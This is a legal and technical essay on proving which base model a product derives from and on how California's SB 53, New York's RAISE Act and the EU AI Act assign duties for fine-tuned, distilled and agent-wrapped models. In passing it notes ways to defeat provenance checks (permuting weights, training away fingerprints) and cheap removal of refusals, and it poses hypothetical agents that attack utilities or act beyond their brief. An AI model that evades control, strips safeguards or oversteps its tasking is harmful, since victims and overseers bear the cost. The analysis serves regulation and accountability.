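The simplest record of a model's ancestry is whatever its uploader declares. On Hugging Face, uploaders can name the base model they used, and the site links the two in a family tree. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these family trees to study 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. They found that licences often became more permissive from parent to child, in many cases contrary to the parent's licence. Most models on the site have no documented parent, and uploaders who ignore a parent's licence may also be careless about recording the parent.

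An uploader's declaration of a model's parent can stay on record through any amount of further training, and an uploader can list several parents for a merged model. But Hugging Face doesn't require proof that these declarations are true. Distillation often goes unrecorded because many people don't regard the teacher model as a parent. Composer 2 wasn't in any of Hugging Face's model trees because Cursor never published its weights.

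### Comparing what two models write

If a company offers a model only as a service, an investigator can still compare its outputs with those of a suspected parent model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives both models the same prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token. Any two competent models will agree on many easy prompts, so the test also compares the company's model with unrelated models. If the company's model agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with the unrelated models, the test classifies it as a derivative.

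In trials on more than 600 models, the test detected 80–90% of the derivatives. Of the models it classified as derivatives, 90–95% were correctly classified. As many as one accusation in ten would therefore be wrong, and the proportion would be higher if a smaller share of the suspects were derivatives. The tested models had between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, so Kimi K2.5 is at least 250 times larger than any of them.

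Heavy further training should weaken this test, because such training is meant to change what the model writes. A merged model may agree with several parents, but less strongly with each. Composer 2 is also hard to test because it receives instructions, tool descriptions and recent files from Cursor's software along with the user's request. An investigator would have to run Kimi K2.5 inside the same software to make a fair comparison.

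### Comparing the weights

Weights provide much better evidence, if the investigator can get both sets. Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the fact that the units in a layer of a neural network have no natural order. Two models trained separately have no reason to put similar units in the same positions, but a modified copy inherits its parent's order. The researchers measure the similarity between two models' weights, then shuffle the units of one model and measure again. If *k* out of *n* shuffles produce at least as much similarity as the original order, then

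p = (k + 1) / (n + 1).

If none of 999 shuffles produces a match as close as the original, p is 0.001, which means independent models would produce a result that extreme at most once in a thousand tests. The researchers tested 210 pairs of models and identified all 69 related pairs.

Someone modifying a model could hide its relationship to the original by rearranging its units and their connections, which doesn't change the model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that matches up the units first. It still separated related models from unrelated ones, but it lacked the mathematical guarantee on false accusations.

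Another method, *REEF*, compares models' internal activity as they process the same text. Zhang, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2024) tested it on descendants of Meta's Llama 2. One had been trained on another 700 billion tokens and still scored 0.996 for similarity, out of a maximum of 1. Meta had trained the original on 2 trillion tokens, so the extra training was 35% of the original amount, just over the EU's threshold. REEF also recognised merged models. But Cursor's training was three times the original amount, more than eight times the proportion tested here, and these results don't establish whether the similarity would survive that much training.

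There is some reason to think it might. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that reinforcement learning changed the weights so little that each step's changes to the trillion-parameter model compressed to a few gigabytes. Small changes can add up, though, and Cursor also did continued pretraining, which may have changed the weights more. It hasn't published how it divided compute between the two.

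A similarity score can't show much about whether one model was built from another until someone has measured how similar unrelated models are. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between statistics taken from the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, and concluded that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's. Huawei denied it. A court would need to know how often two independently trained models correlate this strongly.

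### Planting a mark in advance

An original developer can make its model easier to identify later by training it to give a secret response. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) taught 11 models to give a particular answer to a secret prompt, and the response persisted after ordinary fine-tuning. In *Have You Merged My Model?*, Cong, Ran, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that such fingerprints could also survive merging. Fingerprinting would have been one way to meet SB 1047's traceability duty. However, the developer has to add the fingerprint before publishing the weights, and a modifier who suspects there is one can try to train it away or filter out the response.

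None of these weight-based methods detects distillation, which copies no weights. The planted response would pass to the student only if it happened to appear in the teacher outputs used for training. Investigators have to look for traces of the teacher in the student's writing. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib, Amir and Wallace, 2025) found that shared phrases were an unreliable guide to a student's teacher and that recurring grammatical patterns were more informative. The test involved choosing from a known set of possible teachers, which is easier than searching for an unknown one.

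A teacher's developer can do better by watermarking the teacher's output, which means slightly biasing its choice of words in a way that a statistical test can detect. Sander, Fernandez, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, detected training on watermarked text with a p-value below 0.00001 even when only 5% of the training data was watermarked. But a positive result doesn't prove that a company deliberately distilled the teacher, because the company might have collected the teacher's answers from public websites along with other text.

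### What a court or regulator could prove

A court with the weights of both models could probably establish that a lightly modified model came from a particular base, and could do the same for many heavily modified ones. Outputs alone would more likely justify ordering the company to hand over its weights than settle the question. A finding of no relationship would be weaker evidence than a match, because the modifier might have disguised the model or trained it beyond the range where the tests work.

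The tests also can't show which of two related models came first. Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 should all resemble one another, so a court would need release dates and training records to put them in order. The tests don't measure how much compute a modifier used, either. To apply the one-third threshold, the European Commission would need Cursor's training logs or chip bills, or would have to trust a figure like Robinson's. For distillation without a watermark, records of requests to the teacher model would probably be the best evidence.

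Even after a model's ancestry is proven, showing that the base contributed to a particular harm would take a side-by-side test of the two models. Anyone can download Kimi K2.5, but only Cursor has Composer. Cursor says it uses real users' interactions to train Composer further and can release an improved version several times a day. Unless it keeps every version and a log of who used which one, an investigator who arrives a month after an accident may be unable to test the model that was running at the time.

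## SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: harm caused in combination with other software

Even when a product provably contains a particular base model, the model may have had nothing to do with the harm. Company D's agent, for example, consists largely of ordinary programs, and one of those could cause the damage without A's model contributing. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, has a clause for such cases. Its drafters dropped SB 1047's category of derivatives, so it has no clause for fine-tuned copies. When New York adopted most of the same definitions in 2026, it gave up a provision on distilled models.

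### One exclusion in two versions

Many of SB 53's duties concern "catastrophic risk". In the enacted law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. (A frontier model is, roughly, one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.) The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. In that incident, a frontier model must also do one of three things:

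- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition then excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". The law doesn't define "materially contribute" or "combination". The wording is slightly odd, since it's hard to see how a model could cause a harm without contributing to it. The clause makes sense only if the drafters meant harm caused by the whole combination, of which the model was an unimportant part.

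SB 1047 had a similar exclusion, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). It applied if the model had not materially contributed to "the other software's ability to cause or materially enable the harm". SB 53's drafters cut the reference to the other software's ability, which can change whether the exclusion applies.

Suppose D's agent downloads an existing disk-wiping program, finds a power company with weak security, breaks in and runs the program there, causing a blackout. The program could already wipe disks, so the model arguably added nothing to its ability. Read literally, SB 1047's exclusion would have applied even though the model chose the target and carried out the break-in. A court could have avoided that result by reasoning that the program had no ability to cause this particular blackout until something delivered it to the power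 company. SB 53 makes that argument unnecessary, because its exclusion plainly doesn't apply when the model contributed to the harm itself.

SB 53's exclusion can also apply where SB 1047's doesn't. For example, a model might give someone's attack software a second way into the power company's network, but the attackers then get in by the way they already had. The model improved the software's ability to cause a blackout but contributed nothing to the one that happened. This difference would rarely have mattered, because SB 1047 separately required that a covered model or a derivative had "caused or materially enabled" the harm.

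SB 1047 specified that "other software" included other models, and SB 53 omits those words. The omission probably doesn't change what the term covers, because a model is software in the ordinary sense.

### Whether the exclusion adds anything

SB 53's exclusion is arguably redundant. The main definition already covers only risks that a developer's handling of a model will "materially contribute" to a disaster, and the exclusion removes harms to which the model did not "materially contribute". If a model plays no material part, the risk never met the definition, so there is nothing to exclude. The definition also requires the frontier model itself to help with a weapon, carry out an attack, commit a crime or escape control, so a model that sits idle within other software is even less likely to qualify.

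The drafting history gives this argument a little support. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised the bill in July 2025 without mentioning any exclusions. Its September analysis listed three exemptions that amendments had added, for publicly available information, lawful federal activity and falls in share value. The list left out the exemption for harm caused in combination with other software, although the committee quoted that clause elsewhere. Perhaps the committee left it out because it thought the clause changed nothing, but the list was not meant to be complete.

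However, courts usually try to give every clause of a statute some effect, and this one has two plausible purposes. The main definition covers harm that the developer's activities contribute to, so one purpose could be to exclude cases where the model itself didn't contribute. Suppose A sells its model in a package with a program for controlling chemical plants. The model evades its user's control without doing any damage, and at the same moment a bug in the control program releases a gas that kills 60 people. A's deployment of the package contributed to the deaths, because the plant would not otherwise have had the faulty program. The incident also involved a model evading control, but the model didn't contribute to the deaths, so the exclusion applies. The example is contrived, and it's hard to think of a natural one.

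The exclusion is more useful after an accident. A developer assesses catastrophic risk in advance, by considering what its model might contribute, but it must also report harm that results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which it can identify only afterwards. A may reasonably have worried before release that its model would help an agent attack a power company. If an agent containing the model later carries out such an attack using only the agent's ordinary programs, somebody might argue that the risk A foresaw has materialised. The exclusion gives A a good answer, because its past tense, "did not", refers to what the model actually did. A court could probably reach the same conclusion from the main definition, so the exclusion mostly saves developers from having to argue the point.

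SB 53 repeats the exclusion in its protections for employees who report dangers, where it covers all foundation models (the law's term for broadly trained, general-purpose models), including those trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. An employee who warns the attorney general about a small model inside a dangerous product therefore has to consider how much the model contributes to the danger, unless the warning is about a breach of SB 53 itself.

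### Three versions of D's agent

Suppose first that an attacker uses D's agent to attack a water utility and leaves it unsupervised. A's model finds the weakness, writes the code to exploit it and determines the order of the steps, while D's software only runs the commands. The attack kills more than 50 people. On any sensible reading, the model has materially contributed to the deaths, and A can't invoke the exclusion just because the model needed D's software to send commands.

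SB 53 covers cyberattacks only when a model conducts them with no meaningful human oversight. It therefore leaves out attacks that people carry out from a model's plan, even though the model may have contributed just as much. The July draft had included a model's ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to the committee's summary. SB 1047 had covered precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. Under the enacted SB 53, a detailed plan for poisoning a city's water with a chemical weapon could count as expert-level assistance, but a plan for hacking the pumps would not count if people carried it out.

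In a second version of the story, programmers write all of the attack software themselves and use D's agent for one small task. When the attack finishes, A's model turns a log entry into the message "Maintenance complete". Without the model, the attack would have been the same, but the utility would have seen a less fluent message. The exclusion applies, and so does the argument that it's redundant, since the model didn't carry out a cyberattack. But if the message persuades the utility's staff that the pumps are safe and delays the evacuation by an hour, the model may have contributed materially to the deaths.

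The case is hardest when D's agent can send each request to A's model or to either of two rival models, and picks whichever is cheapest at the time. A's model happens to write the attack code, but either rival would have written code that worked equally well. If a contribution is material only when the harm would not have happened without it, A's model made no material contribution. But "contribute" doesn't naturally mean "be indispensable to", and the code used to break into the utility came from A's model.

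A voting system shows the problem with requiring a model to be indispensable. Suppose the agent attacks only if at least two of its three models approve, and all three do. If any one model had refused, the attack would still have happened, so no model was indispensable, although together they authorised it. A rule that excused all three developers would reward D for installing one more model than the attack needed.

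Another exclusion in SB 53 supports the view that A's model contributed. A developer may disregard information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, but only if it is accessible from "a source other than a foundation model". A therefore can't excuse its model for providing dangerous information by showing that a rival's model would have provided it too. SB 1047 was less strict, since a smaller model's answer could have counted as another source. The SB 53 clause covers information, not actions, but it would be strange if A could use this excuse for an attack when it can't use it for dangerous information.

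### Modified models without derivatives

SB 53 treats the risks of modified models as risks of the original developer's decision to release the base model. It defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with ...". When A publishes its weights, it deploys the model for all of these purposes. If it's foreseeable that somebody like B will spend $100 on removing the refusals, and that the modified model will help someone make a weapon, A's deployment carries a catastrophic risk.

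A's responsibility under this scheme depends on whether the risk was foreseeable and material, and on how much A's release would contribute to it. SB 1047 would have ended A's responsibility at a particular amount of fine-tuning, but this scheme has no such cutoff. A's responsibility for B's version is fairly clear, because the dangerous knowledge came from A. If another company taught the model a skill that A had filtered out, A could argue that its contribution was small or that it couldn't have foreseen the result.

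In a letter that the committee quoted, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups asked for the bill to state that a developer's obligations "do not extend to models that have been substantially modified by unaffiliated parties". The enacted law has no such statement. That is some evidence that the obligations can extend to modified models, but legislators may also have left the statement out because they considered it unnecessary or ran out of time, as the bill was in its final weeks.

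However, SB 53 gives A much more freedom than SB 1047 would have to decide what to do about modification. SB 1047 would have required A to describe in detail how its tests addressed later changes to the model. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must cover, and fine-tuning by outsiders isn't among them. A should consider it, since it's part of the risk of deployment, but the attorney general would struggle to show that a framework with only a vague sentence on the subject broke the law.

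A separate rule in the law requires a developer to publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of an existing frontier model. A large developer decides in its own framework how much change counts as substantial.

### Whether a fine-tuner is a frontier developer

B and C may also have duties of their own. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On the most natural reading, B's and C's models are both frontier models because A's 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP count toward their totals.

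But only a "frontier developer" has duties, and the definition of that term has an extra condition. It covers a person who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specifications for a frontier model. If *C₀* is the compute behind the original and *M* is what the modifier used, the two possible tests are

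broad reading: C₀ + M > 10²⁶ FLOP

narrow reading: M > 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Company | Compute it used itself | Compute behind its model | Frontier developer, broad reading | Frontier developer, narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| B | 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Just over 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | No |
| C | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | No |
| D | None | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | No, because it trained nothing | No |
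| E | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | No | No |

The broad reading relies on the rule for counting compute, which is part of the specifications a frontier developer has to meet. The rule adds the compute for the original training run to the compute for later changes, and it refers to "a preceding foundation model", not to the developer's own preceding model. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *California Enacts Comprehensive AI Safety Law*, is closer to this reading because it defines frontier developers as those who train a model above the threshold and omits the clause about compute the person has used.

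That omission is also the main problem with the broad reading. If inherited compute counts, anyone who trains a frontier model automatically meets the condition, and the clause about what "the person has used" has no effect. Under the narrow reading, every part of the text has an effect. The counting rule prevents A from training a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, adding 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning and claiming that neither stage crossed the threshold. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) likewise describes the threshold as covering pretraining and the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow.

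The committee's explanation also supports the narrow reading. It described a frontier developer as someone who trains such a model, or plans to, and who "has access to the level of compute required to meet that threshold". B doesn't have access to anywhere near that much compute. The legislature declared that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and regulating anybody who spends $100 on fine-tuning would be hard to reconcile with that aim. The narrow reading is the better one, although no court has yet had to choose between the two.

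A frontier model can have no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an unconnected company trains it further with another 6 × 10²⁵. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP makes the finished model a frontier model, but neither company used enough compute to be a frontier developer. The European Commission's one-third rule would at least cover the second company.

For most modifiers the choice of reading matters little in practice, because only a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, can incur a civil penalty. On the broad reading, B would have to publish a short report giving its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any restrictions. It would also have to report serious incidents, but the law provides no fine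 if it does neither. If C were an independent start-up, it would be in much the same position as B, but if it were a subsidiary of a large technology company, it would need a full safety framework on the broad reading and nothing on the narrow one.

Cursor has enough revenue to be a large developer, but SB 53 would not cover Composer 2.5 on either reading. Even with Moonshot's share included, the compute behind the model is about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the estimates given earlier, which is below the law's threshold.

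### What follows from being covered

If A's revenue is above $500 million, it must publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. Whenever it deploys a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

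The committee explained that SB 53 only requires developers to disclose whether and how they manage the risks, and "does not prescribe any particular standards." A large developer must then follow its own framework. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't forbid A to release a dangerous model. If D's agent poisons a city using A's model, A has broken SB 53 only if it ignored its framework, failed to publish or report what the law requires, or misled people.

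The ban on misleading statements could apply to claims about an open-weight model's safeguards. If A told the public that nobody could remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, while its own tests showed that a $100 run could do so, it would have made a false statement about catastrophic risk. A has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

A must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, A must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries from unauthorised access to a model's weights or from loss of control over a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. The list still doesn't cover the injury to the worker who lost a hand because D's maintenance agent relied on an old manual,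 since nobody lost control of the model.

A must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". That covers a disaster caused by D's agent using an unaltered copy of A's model. It's less clear whether it covers one caused by B's version, which B trained and distributes. A could argue that the model is now B's, while the state could reply that an incident involving A's weights pertains to A's model, whoever last adjusted them. The state's reading makes more sense, because B has no duty to report under the narrow definition of a frontier developer, so on A's reading nobody would. B, D or a victim could still report voluntarily as members of the public, but the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and can choose whether to review the public's.

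SB 53's maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, compared with about $50 million for A's first violation under SB 1047, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't let the attorney general recover damages, and it gives victims no claim for compensation. Victims keep their rights under other laws, so they could still sue A as the supplier of a component. They might use A's published framework as evidence of what A knew, but a breach of the framework wouldn't by itself entitle them to compensation.

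### California's definitions in 2026

The California Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether the legislature should change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. On its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department invited comments until 1 June 2026. In August, the state's register of agency reports listed the recommendations as due and showed no filing (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

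The department could use this report to advise on whether inherited compute should make a fine-tuner a frontier developer, but only the legislature can change the law. SB 53 directs the department to favour simple definitions that people can apply before they start training and that outsiders can verify. Those criteria suit the narrow reading, since B and C know how much compute they plan to use but may not know how much A used. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report on putting SB 53 into practice, still lists the question of which companies such policies should cover among the choices facing California.

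On 18 November, Newsom's administration recommended going further, with mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, mandatory independent testing, and a power for the state to order the shutdown of a dangerous model, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Standards for all AI companies might finally give B and C duties, depending on whether lawmakers treat a fine-tuner as a developer. A shutdown order would do little about weights that thousands of people had already downloaded. The recommendations are not law, but Newsom had recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

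### New York's first text and distillation

New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required the developer's safety protocol to include tests of whether others could modify the model, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model.

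It also covered distillation, which SB 1047 and SB 53 leave out. A model counted as a frontier model if training it took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million in compute, or if someone had made it by "knowledge distillation" from such a model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. The term meant any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

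E's model would have fallen far below this category's $5 million threshold. E spent about $340,000 on its training run, and at the same prices $5 million would buy about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 15 times as much as E used. The act counted only the compute for the final training run, so it excluded the cost of obtaining A's answers. It's also doubtful that an 8-billion-parameter model has capabilities similar to a trillion-parameter model's. A rival that trained a model *larger* than A's on A's answers would not have been distilling under this definition.

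Even a $5 million run would not have given E any duties, because the act applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. E would have needed to train more than twenty such models. The provision was aimed at companies that were already large. If A had distilled its own model into a cheaper version for $6 million, the act would have required a safety protocol and safeguards for that version too.

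The duties for a distilled model fell on whoever trained it. Whether A answered for harm that E's model did was a separate matter, and the act had a special test for harm that another person inflicts. In the version introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate would have attributed such harm to a developer if its activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The June version replaced this with three conditions, all of which had to hold:

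- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm;
- the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

Suppose a terrorist uses E's model to make a biological weapon that injures hundreds of people. The state might be able to satisfy the first condition if the crucial knowledge came through A's answers, even though most of E's training text came from elsewhere. On the third, it could argue that A should have blocked dangerous requests or noticed E collecting answers on biology. The second would be much harder to satisfy. A could easily foresee that somebody would distil its model, but a biological attack is a possible consequence of that, not a probable one. The March test had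 no such requirement, so it would have been easier to satisfy. The state would have had the same difficulty with B's version, because people will almost certainly remove an open model's refusals, but any particular release is very unlikely to lead to mass murder.

If E's model did the damage without meaningful human intervention, the three conditions might not have applied, because no human would have inflicted the harm. The state would then have needed to show only that A's release of its model caused or "materially enabled" what E's model did.

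### The version that takes effect in 2027

The legislature replaced this text with one based on SB 53. The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) became law on 27 March 2026, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state opened registration for large developers in November and that the attorney general set up an enforcement unit. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has enacted a third law of this kind.

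The amended RAISE Act repeats SB 53's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and deploy almost word for word, along with the exclusion for combined software. The analysis of B, C and D is therefore the same in both states, including the uncertainty about inherited compute. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that the legislature removed the dollar threshold and the provision on distillation. The legislature also removed the three-part test.

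| | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Models made by distillation | Covered above $5 million of compute | No special rule |
| Harm through another person's act | Three conditions | No special test |
| Release of an unreasonably dangerous model | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
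| Right of victims to sue under the act | None | None |

Both versions let a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. If the attorney general sued A over a disaster involving D's agent, A could blame D, but the act doesn't specify when that argument should succeed. Without the three-part test, a court would have to decide based on whether the risk was foreseeable and whether A's activities materially contributed to the harm.

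E has no duties under the amended act or SB 53 because its model's total training compute is only 2 × 10²³ FLOP. A's training compute doesn't count towards that total because E didn't modify A's model. Even if a regulator added the compute A's servers used to write the 4 billion tokens of answers, at 2 operations per parameter per token, the total would rise by only 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 4%.

A is also unlikely to have duties concerning E's model. Both laws define a catastrophic risk by what a *frontier model* does in the incident, and E's model isn't one. The attorney general might argue that A's model itself gave the expert-level assistance, through the answers E used for training. That would stretch the wording a long way, because the terrorist was using E's model.

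A could use the same gap by distilling its own model into a small one trained from scratch with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither state treats the result as a frontier model, however capable it is. New York's June 2025 text would have covered that model if the training run cost more than $5 million. California encourages but doesn't require A to report serious incidents involving smaller models.

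## The EU AI Act's rules for systems built on another company's model

In California and New York, whether harm caused by D's agent counts against A depends largely on how much A's model contributed to it. The EU's AI Act divides responsibility before any harm occurs. It treats D's product as a model inside a system, with A responsible as provider of the model and D as provider of the system. Later changes can move responsibility for the system to a customer, or possibly to A.

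### A model inside a system

*Recital 97*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that general-purpose models should be "set apart from the notion of AI systems". In Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions*, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. A file of weights fits this definition poorly because it does nothing until a program runs it, but D's agent fits it easily. The European Commission says in an FAQ that an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is a system because it usually has some kind of interface.

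The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur lists a definition of "downstream provider" that covers any company that builds a model into a system, wherever it got the model. If company A supplies its model to company D in the EU and D sells an agent built on it, the European Commission regards A as the provider of the model and D as the likely provider of the system. A still has a model provider's duties while its model runs inside D's product. If A sold its own agent, it would have the duties of both a model provider and a system provider.

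Companies still find this confusing. Endal and colleagues report that Unique AI, a Swiss company that builds agents for banks, obtained a legal opinion that it was only a distributor, a company that passes on somebody else's system, partly because it didn't alter the language model. That is a good reason not to call Unique AI the model's provider, but chaining prompts and adding document retrieval amounts to building a system. The classification matters less for Unique AI because it rules out high-risk uses, which carry most of the Act's duties for systems.

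D could become the provider of A's model without training anything. If A supplies the model to D outside the EU and D then sells its agent inside the EU, A is normally still the model's provider. But the European Commission treats D as the provider if A has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including the use of its model in systems meant for the EU market. D would then have systemic-risk duties for the model and would have to summarise training data it had never seen, while C, which retrained the same model, may have no such duties. D could hardly comply, so in practice A's exclusion would probably keep D's agent out of the EU.

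### Becoming the provider of a high-risk system

The Act's heaviest duties for AI systems apply to high-risk ones. These include systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and systems that serve as safety components of certain regulated products. The provider has to manage risks, keep technical documentation, report serious incidents and put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements before it goes on sale.

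Article 25 moves these duties to another company in three situations. The simplest is rebranding. A recruitment agency that puts its own name on a vendor's high-risk screening tool becomes the tool's provider, even if it changes nothing else.

A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk, regardless of how much compute the modification uses. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system has gone on the market or into use, that the provider did not foresee or plan for in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had assessed it.

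Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants, then uses it to decide on promotions and adds attendance records and video analysis. If the vendor's assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. It is less clear whether it would count if the retailer only retrained the tool on the past year's applications, or lowered the score needed for the shortlist using settings the vendor provides. Schnurr points out that vendors can influence the answer by deciding how many future changes their assessments cover. A vendor that assesses only a narrow set of uses leaves more of its customers at risk of becoming providers.

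Finally, a company that gives a high-risk purpose to a system that wasn't high-risk becomes the provider of the resulting system. This rule covers general-purpose chatbots and applies even if the company makes no technical change to them.

These rules work badly when a change in one component affects another company's system. In one of Schnurr's variants, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside its screening tool with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. The vendor is already the provider, so it would at most have to assess the tool again. But if the tool sends its requests to A's servers and A makes the replacement, A could become the provider of a recruitment tool it has never seen, because Article 25, read literally, also applies to third parties that modify a system. A could reduce that risk by keeping old versions available, and the vendor could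 plan for updates in its assessment.

Schnurr also describes a hospital where one system's risk scores set the alarm thresholds of another. An update that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients could make the alarms less reliable. Because nobody has changed the alarm system and the first vendor had planned the update, there may be no substantial modification, and so no new provider to assess the combination.

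Autonomous agents cause a different problem, because the change-of-purpose rule assumes that somebody chose the new purpose. Suppose a manager asks D's agent to prepare for Monday's interviews, and the agent ranks the applicants without being asked. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

### What the first provider and its suppliers still owe

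The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, changed the rules for when responsibility moves to a new provider. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the first provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must cooperate closely with the new provider. It must supply enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the first provider has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one.

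A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or other component for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. Companies that release components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose AI models, so A can't rely on it even if it gives its weights away.

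A probably couldn't make an agreement with everyone who downloads its weights and builds a high-risk system. A standard licence might be enough if it specified the help A would provide, though the text doesn't address this. The Omnibus also extended the fines for breaching other high-risk duties to both of these duties. According to Endal and colleagues, the maximum fine is the same as for providers of general-purpose models.

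### An employer screens job applicants with a chatbot

Suppose D also sells a general office chatbot built on A's model. An employer connects the chatbot to its recruitment software and uses it to turn a job description and a batch of CVs into a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr considers an almost identical example and concludes that the company that builds the tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the chatbot's purpose. A is still the provider of the model, and D is still the provider of the chatbot it sells to everyone else.

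If the tool ranks women below equally qualified men, the failure counts mainly against the employer under the Act. The employer had to test for that risk and document the tool, and it has to report serious incidents. A and D may have to supply information, but neither has to assess this tool. Other laws govern compensation for the rejected applicants.

D's description of the chatbot could change this result. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk classification treat a system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude those uses. On that view, if D presented the chatbot this way, D would have been selling a high-risk system from the start. The employer would have been a deployer, a professional user with lighter duties, unless it rebranded or substantially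 modified the chatbot.

D can easily avoid this by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. If suitably worded, that ban would also release D from the first provider's duty to help, so the employer would take on full responsibility and lose its right to D's documentation. The employer might still invoke the rule on written agreements, which covers suppliers of whole systems and has no exception for forbidden uses. D would reply that it never supplied the chatbot for recruitment, and it is unclear from the text which of them is right.

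If the employer also fine-tunes A's model on ten years of its own hiring decisions, it remains the provider of the screening tool. But the Act requires the training data for high-risk systems to meet quality criteria, and those criteria would now clearly apply to the employer's hiring records. If past managers favoured men, the fine-tuned model could learn to do so too. The Act lets the employer process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

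A run like this would use far less compute than the threshold for becoming the provider of the modified model, but the employer is still responsible for its effects because the model is part of a high-risk system.

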